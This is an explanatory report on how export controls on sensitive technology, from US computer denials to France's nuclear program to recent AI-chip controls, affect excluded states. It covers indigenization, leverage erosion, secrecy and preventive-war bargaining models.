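# How Controls on Sensitive Technology Affect the States They Exclude

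## What supply controls are and how their effects are judged

Governments that lead in a technology with military uses often restrict its sale to states they do not want to have it. They have restricted machine tools, nuclear equipment and rocket parts, and since 2022 the United States has restricted the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such restrictions limit what the excluded state can buy, and may also change how it spends its money, whom it buys from, how much it hides and what it will bargain over. These changes can either serve or defeat the purpose of the restrictions.

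In one early case, from the 1960s, France was building its own nuclear forces against the wishes of its ally, the United States. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) records President Lyndon Johnson's order to withhold help from French work on nuclear warheads and strategic delivery systems. The order applied to private companies as well as government agencies. Officials were to stop a sale if it would help the French program by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs", or if it would mark the United States as a major supplier.

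The order soon had to be applied to computers, which weapons designers needed for their calculations. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied to a November 1964 query about two pending computer sales. He thought the decision depended largely on whether the "inhibiting effect" on the French program would justify interfering in trade, and he wanted more time to decide. He also urged approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, because he thought refusal would cause the French only minor technical trouble and would look like a broken promise under a 1959 agreement.

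The ban on advanced computers for French weapons design was still in force in 1975, when Control Data Corporation, a US manufacturer, applied for a license to sell France its CDC 7600. Henry Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976). He expected a refusal to offend the French, whose designers would either do without the machine or improvise with several weaker American computers they already had. He wrote that a refusal might slow the program "somewhat" but would not stop it.

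### Terms and instruments

A supply control restricts the sale or transfer of a good, service or know-how to certain buyers, usually through export licenses. An excluded state is one that a control is meant to keep from getting a technology, or that loses access because of the control. Exclusion can be limited to certain users within a state. According to a seminar presentation by the historian Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, France was the leading European user of large computers in 1969, with 148 of them, and Control Data alone had 32 machines there. This suggests that the US government was trying to keep computers from one kind of user, not from French buyers in general.

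The basic instrument is the control list, a catalog of items that exporters may not ship to some or all destinations without a license. Officials can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions, and a slow decision delays the buyer even if the license is granted. End-user and end-use rules depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do with the item, so an exporter may need a license to ship a computer to a weapons laboratory but not to ship the same computer to a weather service.

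A weapons program can get around a control list by buying goods that are not on it. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to show that the United Kingdom had information by 1976 about Pakistan's purchases of uncontrolled dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Supplier governments then needed several years to coordinate controls on particular items. Catch-all rules address this problem by requiring a license even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that the buyer wants it for a weapons program.

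Some rules also cover goods made abroad. Under the US *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls under US controls once controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, typically 25 percent. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign product can be controlled because its maker used American technology, software or equipment, even if it has no American content. Both rules address foreign availability, the extent to which a buyer can get a controlled item from sellers outside the control. They also give foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American inputs. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of firms that inflate the stated value of their non-US inputs to stay under the threshold.

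A rule about shipments fits AI imperfectly because AI developers need compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and they can rent it. Through remote access, they can use chips in another country over a network without anyone exporting the chips to them.

### The control bodies

A buyer refused by one seller can try another, so supplier governments have formed several groups to coordinate their controls. None of the four groups below is based on a treaty, and each member government issues its own licenses.

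The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the Cold War group in which the United States and its allies agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. It operated from 1949 to 1994, and its results varied by technology.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which used Canadian and US technology. Its members agreed on a list of nuclear items whose export would require international safeguards. They published their guidelines in 1978 and, as Stewart recounts, did not meet again until 1991. They extended the controls to dual-use goods only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

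Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict trade in missiles and their components. Its strictest rules apply to systems that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometers.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, has covered conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996. Its members exchange information and agree on control lists, but unlike CoCom's members, they cannot veto one another's sales.

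The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods such as AI chips. After Congress passed new legislation in 2018, BIS named fourteen categories of emerging technology, including AI, as candidates for control.

### Intended and secondary effects

A government that imposes controls may hope for denial, meaning that the excluded state never gets the technology. Failing that, it may hope to delay the state or raise the price it pays. Denial seems to be the least common of these outcomes. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviews the history of controls on weapons of mass destruction and concludes that denial efforts since the Cold War "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states. Judging the effects of controls therefore depends largely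 on how long the delay lasted and what it cost each side.

A secondary effect is a change in the excluded state's choices that follows from a control, beyond the direct loss of the controlled item. The most discussed is indigenization, in which a state replaces imports with its own designs, factories and suppliers. In 1966 the French government launched its first national computing program. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the program's archives, places it in the context of Charles de Gaulle's Cold War foreign policy. The American refusals of the preceding years may not fully explain the program, because the French files it cites also include a 1965 memorandum on the rapid growth of foreign investment in French electronics, which would have been a worry even without an embargo.

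An excluded state may also buy through front companies and hide its purchases. Or it may find a second-tier supplier, a state or network outside the group of established suppliers that sells sensitive technology, often after acquiring it while under controls itself. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) identified Russia, China and North Korea as the most significant such sellers at the time. He judged that traditional nonproliferation tools had little effect on their trade, though he allowed that those tools might sometimes slow a program or make it more expensive.

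Excluded states can also respond politically, by retaliating with controls of their own or contesting the legitimacy of the system. Developing countries have long argued that nuclear export controls infringe their treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) traces the latest round of this dispute to UN General Assembly resolutions put forward in 2021, 2022 and 2024 by China, itself a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Controls can also affect when a government decides to start a program. A government that expects tighter rules may start early, while one that faces high costs may postpone the decision. It may also settle for hedging, which means developing the ability to make a weapon or strategic technology quickly without yet making it.

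Secondary effects are often unintended but not necessarily counterproductive. An excluded state that spends money on an inferior home-built component has less for the rest of its program. Secret purchases can leave a trail for intelligence services. The US ban on computer sales to France also gave Washington something to trade. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1975), reported strong interest among US officials in relaxing the ban in return for French concessions, such as a more helpful position on civil nuclear exports. They doubted that approving one computer would gain much in return. The following year Kissinger was more hopeful and suggested that approving the sale could make it easier to win French support for tighter NSG guidelines.

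Controls also harm the state that imposes them. Most of the unintended consequences in CNAS's analysis are harms of this kind, such as lost sales and obstacles to joint research with allies. They matter in deciding whether a control is worth having, but they have little bearing on how it affects the excluded state, except where lost sales strengthen a foreign competitor from which that state can then buy.

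### Delay and frustration

The delay effect of a control is how much later a state gets a capability than it would have without the control. The frustration effect is the trouble the control causes inside the state's program, such as failed purchases, poor substitutes and abandoned technical routes. Because the two often occur together, it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

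A missile program might need an engine that takes six years to develop and a guidance system that takes four, with two teams working in parallel. If a control sets the guidance team back eighteen months through failed orders and a discarded design, the guidance system takes five and a half years. The control has frustrated the team's work, but the missile is still ready in year six. If a licensing office instead holds up an essential engine part for a year and then approves it, the missile is a year late, although nobody has had to change a supplier or a design.

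A long record of failed purchases is therefore weak evidence of delay unless the missing items were holding up the whole program. Failed purchases can still matter, since a state may finish on time with a weapon that is less reliable or more expensive than the one it wanted.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Any estimate of a control's effect depends on what would have happened without the control, which nobody can observe. Dates alone can mislead, as the French hydrogen bomb shows. France tested its first fission device in February 1960 and its first thermonuclear device in August 1968. That interval of eight and a half years was the longest of the first five nuclear powers. The United States took a little over seven years, Britain and the Soviet Union between four and five, and China less than three. Because the United States was withholding computers and other assistance from France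 for part of this time, France's slow pace looks like a success for the controls.

*The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) gives a different explanation. Pierre Billaud, who directed the main French weapons-design center from 1962 to 1966, recalls that the Defense Ministry refused to fund thermonuclear research and that the scientists lacked a central design idea until April 1967. They already had powerful American computers. Machine time was still scarce, and a serious quarrel broke out in 1965 when one branch head wanted all of it for a new program, but Billaud thought the problem was conceptual and more computing would not solve it. On his account, the shortage of computing caused frustration but little or no delay, and it may not have resulted from the US refusals. Billaud lost his post over the slow progress, so he has an interest in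 how readers assign the blame. Even so, his account is enough to show that the interval between two tests cannot simply be attributed to a control.

Selection also makes the effects of controls hard to judge. Governments aim controls at states that already want the technology, so a simple comparison will tend to find more weapons programs among controlled states than among others, even if the controls work. Comparisons can also miss successes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that if the threat of economic and political sanctions persuades the more vulnerable states never to start a program, sanctions will mostly be imposed on states that were prepared to bear them. The same may be true of supply controls, which are a different tool, though sanctions can also deter states that don't need foreign equipment.

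The French documents suggest a bias in the opposite direction. Rusk wanted to know whether a refusal would have much effect before he recommended one, and Kissinger favored lifting a control partly because the French program had advanced too far for the control to matter. If officials routinely reason this way, they will impose and keep controls mainly where they are most likely to work, and a study of those controls will overstate how effective controls are in general.

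The third obstacle is secrecy. Excluded states conceal their programs and purchases, and controlling states conceal their policies and sometimes the exceptions they make. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes how the Nixon administration secretly reversed the policy of not cooperating with France. A researcher who relied on the public record of those years would have counted France as a state denied American help while it was receiving some.

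Different kinds of evidence help with different obstacles. Studies of firms are the best at showing roughly what would have happened without controls, because a sudden cutoff often affects some companies and spares similar ones. But the outcomes they measure, such as patents or sales, may be only distantly related to whether a state can build a working weapon. Comparisons of many states are better at dealing with selection, provided that researchers can compare states with a similar interest in the technology and a similar industrial base, but they depend on start and finish dates that governments may have hidden. Archival case histories do the most to overcome secrecy, usually decades later. They can show what officials knew and why a program changed course, but a history of one country, such as France, offers no comparable case without the embargo.

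The record of AI controls includes frequent public measurements, because developers release models that outsiders can test. But the record is only a few years long, and it depends on chip purchases and smuggling that the participants have strong reasons to hide.

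## The economics of being cut off: buy elsewhere, make do or build

An excluded state often has more choices than doing without or improvising, the two Kissinger expected of the French. It can buy from a seller not bound by the controls, buy illegally, use an inferior substitute, make the item at home or give up the project. Its choice depends on the price of each option, how long it takes and how well the result works.

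### The options and what makes them attractive

The simplest option for an excluded state is usually to buy from another seller, so officials check foreign availability before they impose a control. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how BIS did this for a 2007 rule on exports to China with possible military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories. After receiving public comments, BIS reviewed the products' military uses, the extent of US exports and the products' availability from other countries, and removed 18 categories.

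Even a willing new seller may not solve the problem quickly. The buyer has to test the new product and may have to redesign equipment around it, and the seller may have no spare capacity. After the 2007 rule, purchases from other countries did not make up for the American goods Chinese firms lost. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* estimates that a tariff change that raises prices by 1 percent reduces trade by about 0.76 percent at first and by about 2 percent in the long run, with the full adjustment taking seven to ten years. These figures suggest that trade relationships change slowly, though they don't carry over directly to a ban, which forces buyers to switch suppliers.

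Buying illegally through middlemen and shell companies can be faster. But Goswami (2026) notes in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a discussion paper from an Indian think tank, that it may not give a state secure long-term access. Smuggled equipment also usually comes without the maker's engineers or a supply of spare parts, so smuggling works better for small items that need little service than for large machines that need regular repair.

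An inferior substitute works if the user can make up for poor quality with quantity or time. Several slow computers can sometimes do the job of a fast one, but adding more ordinary lathes doesn't help if none of them can cut a part to the required tolerance. Giving up makes sense if the project was only marginally worthwhile, but a government that believes its survival depends on a weapon will probably try everything else first.

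Home production has a large fixed cost, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the market. Suppose that development costs 500, that home-made units then cost as much as legal imports did, and that a smuggler charges 5 more per unit. A state that needs 20 units would pay the smuggler 100 extra, which is less than the cost of development. A state that needs 200 would pay 1,000 extra, so building is cheaper. A large civilian market can therefore make a component worth developing at home even if the weapons program needs only a few.

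Developing a technology at home takes skills as well as money. Goswami considers it most feasible for countries that already have scientific and engineering expertise and the political will to pay for years of work. Some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. A factory with complete drawings may still produce mostly scrap until its workers learn which small deviations matter. The more tacit the knowledge, the less a state gains from stealing documents or taking apart a smuggled example.

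He, Li and colleagues (2024), Chinese science-policy researchers, put more weight on leakage in *Evolutionary Analysis of Foreign Technology Export Controls and Response Strategies*. They argue that ideas and products can spill over at any stage of innovation, which gives leading countries a reason to restrict them. Both points can apply to the same technology. The principle of a jet engine is in textbooks, but the skill of casting its turbine blades is much harder to acquire.

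### Denial as protection

An infant industry is one that cannot yet compete with established foreign producers but might after some years of practice. Governments that want to protect it during that time usually put a tariff on imports. A supply control can have a similar effect, but a foreign government imposes it.

Suppose an imported part costs 100, a new home producer can make it for 150, and experience cuts the producer's cost by 10 percent a year. In its fifth year the producer can make the part for about 98. If imports are available, nobody pays 150 in the first year, so the producer never reaches the fifth. If a control stops the imports, customers have to buy at home or go without, so the producer gets guaranteed buyers and the chance to learn. It may also get state money, because a government that had been content to import now has a security reason to subsidize the industry.

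Firms that already buy little from abroad may benefit immediately. Columbia Business School summarizes a working paper based on an AI analysis of more than 800,000 corporate documents. Most companies reacted negatively to economic pressure from governments, but some that depended less on foreign suppliers saw a chance to take market share from competitors.

Supply controls protect a country's infant industries less well than tariffs do. A government designing a tariff can exempt the machinery those industries need, but a foreign government designing a control may withhold both the product and the machines for making it. Studies cited by He and colleagues find that imports of high-tech goods significantly promote research in the importing country, so a control can remove a source of learning along with the competition.

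The excluded state doesn't decide how long export controls will protect its producers from foreign competition. According to He and colleagues, leading countries have to restrict their core technologies while relaxing controls on mature ones, because sales of the mature ones pay for further research. A home producer that has just learned to make a part may then face cheap imports again. Private investors who foresee this will hesitate to invest, leaving more of the cost to the state. The state can respond by blocking the imports itself.

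### Research toward the scarce input

Directed innovation is the tendency of research to move toward whatever has become scarce or expensive. An engineer who finds a way to use 10 percent less of a cheap material saves little. If the material's price triples, the same discovery saves three times as much, so more engineers will look for ways to use less of the material or new ways to make it. For an excluded state, that may mean building its own version of a controlled computer or writing software that runs well on weaker ones.

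Liu and colleagues point to a case in which China was the supplier. In 2010 it cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. A 2025 study by Alfaro and co-authors found that the cuts led to new sources of supply and more innovation in industries that use rare earths heavily. This happened around the world, including in countries with strong laboratories and plenty of capital. A poorer excluded state would have the same incentive but might not be able to act on it.

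Research on the missing input can displace other research rather than add to the total. If a country has a fixed number of good materials scientists and half of them start working on a controlled alloy, their earlier projects will suffer.

### A worked example

Suppose a state would import 10 units of a component every year from year 1, but a control blocks all of them. In year 6 the state starts making the component at home, producing 2 units that year and doubling its output every year after. The table compares this output with the blocked imports.

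| Year | Home output | Total home output so far | Total imports without the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 70 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 80 |
| 9 | 16 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 32 | 62 | 100 |
| 11 | 64 | 126 | 110 |

Annual home output passes the lost imports in year 9, when the state makes 16 units instead of importing 10. By then the state has had 30 units in total, compared with the 90 it would have imported, so someone who looked only at that year's output might wrongly conclude that the control had backfired. Cumulative output passes cumulative imports only in year 11. The control served its purpose if the controlling government cared about the first ten years, but failed if the government wanted to keep the state dependent on imports.

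The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If home output grows by 50 percent a year instead of doubling, annual output passes annual imports in year 10 and cumulative output passes cumulative imports in year 14. Quality matters less as long as growth is fast. If output doubles every year but each home-made unit is worth only half an imported one, both crossings come one year later than they would at equal quality.

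In the example so far, the home industry exists because of the control. Suppose instead that the state would have started the home line in year 9 anyway, for instance because its civilian industry was growing. The control then only brought the line forward by three years. By the end of year 11, the state has made 126 units at home, compared with 14 without the control.

That gap looks enormous because output is still doubling, which cannot continue forever. If production levels off at 64 units a year, the early line reaches that level in year 11 and the later one would have reached it in year 14. From year 14 on, annual home output is the same in both cases. A new home industry is therefore weak evidence of a control's effect unless one knows what the state was already planning. The French computing program of 1966 is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it may have had motives besides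 the embargo.

### Building before the cutoff

A state can start building before a control is imposed. In the simplest model, it does so when building costs less than the expected loss from a cutoff, which is the chance of a cutoff times the loss it would cause. Suppose a home industry costs 60 to build and a cutoff would cause a loss of 200. If the chance of a cutoff is 10 percent, the expected loss is 20, and building isn't worth it. Building becomes worthwhile once the state puts the chance above 30 percent, because the expected loss is then more than 60.

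The anticipatory effect means that states not yet excluded can respond to controls too. When a supplier cuts off one customer, its other customers may revise their estimates of their own risk. A state that raises its estimate from 10 to 50 percent will start a home industry even though no supplier has refused it anything. The effect also makes controls harder to study, because researchers often compare targeted states with untargeted ones. If the untargeted states are also building home industries in response, the comparison will understate how much indigenization the control caused.

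The calculation assumes that the home industry would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the benefit in a cutoff is 100 instead of 200, and even a 50 percent chance of a cutoff no longer justifies spending 60. The size of the loss also depends on how easily the state could find a replacement. Silicon Continent's *Trading with Bullies* explains a model by the economist Olivier Kooi in which the best subsidy for an industry is proportional to how much the price of its capital goods would rise in the conflict a country is preparing for. Semiconductor capacity, unlike capacity to grow corn, would become far more expensive in a crisis over Taiwan, because chips have few substitutes and few places make them.

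Firms can also prepare without being told to. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) finds that political alignment between countries affects their use of sanctions, and suggests that tension alone can lead firms to change suppliers and investment plans in advance because they are less sure of future rules. A firm will often prepare less than its government would like, since it pays the full cost of a more expensive supplier while the whole country shares the security benefit. Governments can make up the difference with subsidies.

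The risk of pressure alone is not enough to predict what a country will build, because the political dispute behind a possible cutoff also matters. Becko and O'Connor's *Strategic Resilience* models a small country that expects a larger trading partner to use trade taxes to reward concessions or punish refusals. If the two countries agree about those concessions, or disagree very strongly, the small country uses subsidies only to get better trade prices over time. Its choice of industries changes when the disagreement is moderately low.

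### How leverage wears away

If customers prepare for a cutoff, the supplier loses some of its ability to threaten one. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this problem. In the model, one dominant country, called the hegemon, sells an input to firms in many other countries. First, every government sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. Then the hegemon threatens to cut off foreign firms unless they pay or make concessions. Finally, firms in all the countries produce their goods.

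A foreign firm gives in to the hegemon's demands as long as complying leaves it at least as well off as losing the input. The hegemon's power over the firm is therefore the difference between what the firm earns with the input and without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a firm earns 100 with the input and 60 without it, so the hegemon can demand up to 40. The firm's government then subsidizes a domestic alternative. The firm now earns only 90 with the foreign input, because it no longer uses the most efficient mix of inputs, but it could earn 75 without it. The hegemon can demand only 15, and the firm keeps 75 instead of 60. The country benefits if the subsidy is cheap enough, even though the firm produces less value than before.

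In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes the whole gap between what a country earns with the foreign input and what it would earn without it. The country then gains nothing from using the input, and using it keeps the home alternative small and inefficient. So every government bans the foreign input, and the hegemon loses all its power. Every country would have been better off without a hegemon to make threats. Clayton and colleagues treat this complete separation as an extreme case. In their general model, countries only tend to move away from what the hegemon controls.

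The hegemon can keep more of its power by committing itself to restraint. If it could credibly promise to take only 10 of the firm's 100, the firm would keep 90 and its government would have much less reason to build an alternative. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organizations can serve as such a commitment. But the hegemon will be most tempted to break its promise when its customers are most dependent.

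Leverage in the model also falls quickly once other sellers appear. A hegemon whose share of an input drops from 95 to 85 percent loses much of its power, because the share left to other sellers triples from 5 to 15 percent. That extra supply may be enough for a medium-sized country to withstand pressure. Small investments in alternatives can therefore greatly reduce a near-monopolist's leverage.

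Some of the model's assumptions fit supply controls poorly. Its main application is financial services, such as payment systems, which become more useful as more people join. This is less true of machine tools and centrifuges. The hegemon in the model also wants payments or concessions, while a government that restricts nuclear equipment may not be willing to sell it at any price. And governments in the model can't build an alternative after a cutoff, so they can only prepare beforehand. That assumption is reasonable over a few years but not over the decades that many weapons programs last.

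In this model, expected coercion erodes a supplier's leverage more than past coercion does. Using a threat matters if it leads other countries to expect more threats. The supplier might therefore lose little leverage from a control that other governments see as narrow and exceptional, but a lot from one they see as the start of a pattern.

*Strategic (Dis)Integration*, by Becko and O'Connor (2025), models how a country should build leverage in peacetime if it expects to use trade as a weapon later. It concludes that the country should encourage foreigners to invest in ways that make their prices more sensitive to a later interruption of trade. In its estimates for the United States and China, the best American policy promotes both imports and exports. The model does not cover how using leverage wears it down, but it implies that restricting trade early leaves a country with less leverage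 later, because the target will have invested less in ways that depend on continued trade. Liu and colleagues add that such strategies should account for innovation in the target country, which can reduce the leverage further and give both sides more reason to separate.

### When building at home fails

Building an alternative can be harder than these models imply, even for a state that spends heavily, because many technologies depend on dozens of specialized suppliers, each with its own tacit knowledge, and a product may not work if one input is missing. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of learning to make any one input within five years. If it needs 5 inputs, it has about a 59 percent chance of making all of them. If it needs 30, the chance is about 4 percent. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which is too pessimistic if learning to make one input helps with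 the next. Even so, a state can learn to make most of the inputs and still be unable to make the product.

The state has to replace only the inputs the control covers, because it can import the rest. A broader control therefore gives it more to replace, but also gives home suppliers a larger market. Goswami thinks broad controls create strong incentives for independent development and are hard to enforce. He expects better results from narrow controls on items that are difficult to copy.

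A state that is cut off may also learn more slowly. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022) models producers as picking up ideas from the foreign inputs they use, so each industry's future productivity depends on how productive its trading partners are. A country that replaces advanced imports with its own weaker products loses access to some of those ideas, and may fall further behind even while its home industry grows.

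Goswami expects many excluded states to end up stronger, but he acknowledges that developing the most complex technologies at home can take decades and is not always economical. Even when protected firms grow, the economy as a whole may not gain. Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that Russian firms under sanctions after the 2014 annexation of Crimea did better because of government subsidies. Taxpayers paid for those subsidies, and the money might have produced more elsewhere in the economy.

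How much a technological lag matters depends on what the state needs. A centrifuge that enriches uranium can serve a weapons program even if foreign machines are far more efficient. A chip factory that is several years behind may be able to supply a missile program but still struggle to sell to customers who can buy abroad.

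## How denial changes bargaining, secrecy and the risk of war

While an excluded state works on its own version of a weapon, the states that tried to keep the weapon from it can tolerate the program, pay the state to stop, or attack. The best choice depends on how close the program is to success, which outsiders rarely know. A supply control can slow the program, but it can also make it harder to watch.

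### Watching and waiting

The political scientists Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model this decision as a game between two states that want the same prize, such as territory or influence. One state, the builder, can invest in a nuclear weapon. The other, the observer, wants to prevent this. Every round has the same steps:

1. The observer either attacks or offers the builder a share of the prize. If the builder refuses the offer, they fight.
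2. If they stay at peace, the builder can invest in its program, which has two stages. Each round of investment has a fixed chance of completing the current stage, and a lucky builder completes both at once.
3. The observer may then learn which stage the program has reached, but often it learns nothing. It finds out immediately if the builder gets the weapon.

A weapon would improve the builder's odds in a war, so the observer would have to offer it a larger share from then on. The builder therefore invests whenever it can, unless a deal rewards restraint. An observer willing to fight over a second-stage program attacks as soon as it learns of it. It may also attack after too many rounds without news, because its suspicion grows.

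Suppose the builder has a 30 percent chance per round of completing the first stage and a 10 percent chance of completing the second. After one round without news, the observer should estimate a 28 percent chance that the program has reached the second stage. That estimate rises to 77 percent after five rounds and 94 percent after ten. If the second stage were easier, with a 50 percent chance of completion per round, the estimate would never pass 43 percent, because a program that had reached that stage would probably have produced a weapon already.

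Much of the outcome therefore depends on luck. The builder may finish before the observer expects, or the observer may attack a program that is still stuck in the first stage, which Bas and Coe call a mistaken war.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes a test of the theory on historical nuclear programs. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases in which intelligence estimates put success less than four years away, compared with 1.9 percent of other cases. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The data set has 219 cases, so the comparison of attacks rests on small numbers.

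The estimates are also mostly American, even where another state was the likely attacker. For several programs without estimates, Bas and Coe assumed that nobody thought success was near, because the builder had not yet completed a suitable reactor. They made this assumption about Iraq's program before 1981 and Syria's before 2007, although Israel bombed both. Some attackers evidently don't wait until a weapon seems close. A summary of Fuhrmann's work, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programs and notes that many of the targets were officially peaceful and under international inspection.

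### When attacking is worth it

Even an observer that knows the program is in its last stage will attack only if war is better than waiting. Let p be its chance of winning a war now and p′ its chance once the builder has the weapon. Let λ be the chance that the weapon arrives in a given round, and δ the weight the observer puts on the next round compared with this one. War costs the observer a and both sides together c, measured as shares of the prize. In Bas and Coe's model, the observer attacks if

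λ × δ/(1 − δ) × [(p − p′) − c] > (1 − p) + a

The left side is what the observer expects to lose by letting the program continue. The cost of war reduces this loss, because the observer makes the offers and can keep what both sides save by not fighting. The right side is what the observer gives up this round by fighting. Its expected payoff from war is only its chance of winning minus its costs, whereas in peace it could keep the whole prize this round, since a builder close to a weapon will accept a bad offer.

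Suppose the observer's chance of winning would fall from 90 to 60 percent, war costs each side 5 percent of the prize, and δ is 0.9. If the weapon has a 20 percent chance of arriving each round, the left side is 0.2 × 9 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.36 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the observer attacks. If the chance is 5 percent, the left side falls to 0.09 and the observer tolerates the program. The observer attacks when the chance is above about 8 percent.

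Both sides would be better off if the builder could commit to never using its new strength to demand more, but nothing holds it to that promise once it has the weapon. In this model, war results from that inability to commit, even when neither side is mistaken about the other's aims.

### What a control changes

In the example above, a control that cuts the builder's chance of success from 20 to 5 percent per round removes the reason for war. Because nobody attacks, the builder keeps investing and eventually gets the weapon, which the control has only delayed.

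Bas and Coe find that when a control slows the program only slightly, the observer is willing to wait just as long as before. The builder has the same number of attempts, each with a lower chance of success, so the weapon becomes less likely and war more likely. A large slowdown usually makes the observer more patient. This gives the builder more attempts, which can make the weapon more likely overall despite the slower progress.

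A simplified program with one stage shows how. If the chance of success is 20 percent a year and the observer waits three years before attacking, the builder has a 49 percent chance of succeeding first. If a control cuts the annual chance to 15 percent and the observer still waits three years, the builder's overall chance falls to 39 percent. But if the control cuts the annual chance to 10 percent and the observer now waits eight years, the overall chance rises to 57 percent. The waiting times are invented, but the abstract of *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* draws the same general conclusion, that policies meant to delay nuclear programs may encourage proliferation.

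A control also gives the builder a reason to hide, since sellers may refuse a buyer whose purpose they know. The next table combines the two effects to show the chance that the builder gets the weapon first. It uses Bas and Coe's formula for an observer that attacks only when it has evidence of a second-stage program.

| Chance of completing the second stage, per round | 30% chance of detection per round | 10% chance of detection per round |
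|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 71% |
| 10% | 27% | 53% |

A control that halves the program's speed without affecting secrecy lowers the builder's chance from 45 to 27 percent. If the control also drives the program into hiding, the chance rises to 53 percent, higher than with no control. The net effect therefore depends on whether the control makes the program harder or easier to detect. Secret purchases can expose a program, while domestic production can hide one, as it did in Iraq after the 1981 strike.

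Poorer monitoring also makes mistaken wars more likely. An observer that expects to learn little by waiting is more likely to act on suspicion alone.

### Deals and their timing

Instead of attacking, the observer can offer the builder something in return for stopping. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that the two sides can reach such a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict, because avoiding that damage makes a deal worthwhile for both. A control that slows a program enough to remove the danger of war may therefore also remove the observer's reason to offer a deal.

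The second result is that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A builder caught cheating on a late deal faces immediate conflict, which is a stronger threat than the sanctions that enforce an early deal. But a builder close to a weapon also has more to give up, so a late deal has to be more generous. Between these stages, the builder probably has too much to give up to accept a modest offer, while the threat of immediate attack is still hard to believe.

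The prospect of a later deal can prevent an early one, because a builder that expects a better offer will refuse the first and continue its program. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of deals over nuclear programs supports their predictions. That record is better evidence of when states made deals than of why builders refused earlier ones.

If these results hold, a control that slows a program early in its development gives negotiators more time to offer a deal that requires only small concessions, but one that slows it midway prolongs the period when a deal is hardest to reach.

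### Hedging as a bargaining asset

Some states may want the ability to build a nuclear weapon mainly for what they can get by giving it up. Tristan Volpe, a political scientist, argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that such a state has the most leverage when it first acquires the means to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel. Before that point, its threat to build a weapon isn't credible. If the program advances much further, the state must do more to convince others that it will stop, and the program becomes harder to reverse.

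This conflicts in part with Bas and Coe, who expect deals close to the end of a program. They differ because Volpe emphasizes that an advanced program makes the state's promise to stop less believable, while Bas and Coe emphasize that it makes the other side's threat to attack more believable. North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States does not clearly fit either theory. North Korea already had a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium when it agreed to freeze them in return for a promise of two new reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil.

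Supply controls can limit hedging by keeping a state from getting sensitive equipment. But they also lead a state that already has the equipment to value it more, because the state couldn't easily buy replacements if a deal broke down. It may then demand more in return for dismantling a plant, or agree only to stop running it.

### Why a target would comply

A deal also requires the excluded state to believe that the controls will end if it complies. Thomas Schelling made the general point in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to punish someone for taking a step works only if it comes with an assurance that they won't be punished otherwise.

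Suppose the target would gain 100 if the controls ended and lose 50 by complying. If it thinks the controls will end with 80 percent probability if it complies and 20 percent if it doesn't, complying raises its expected gain by 60, which is more than the 50 it would lose, so it should agree. If the first probability is only 30 percent, complying raises its expected gain by only 10, so it should refuse. Harsher controls make relief more valuable, but they do little to encourage compliance if the target doesn't expect complying to bring relief.

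In the 1990s, the UN Security Council made lifting its embargo on Iraqi oil conditional on disarmament. But in a 1997 speech the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had other reasons to resist inspectors, but her speech reduced what it could hope to gain by cooperating.

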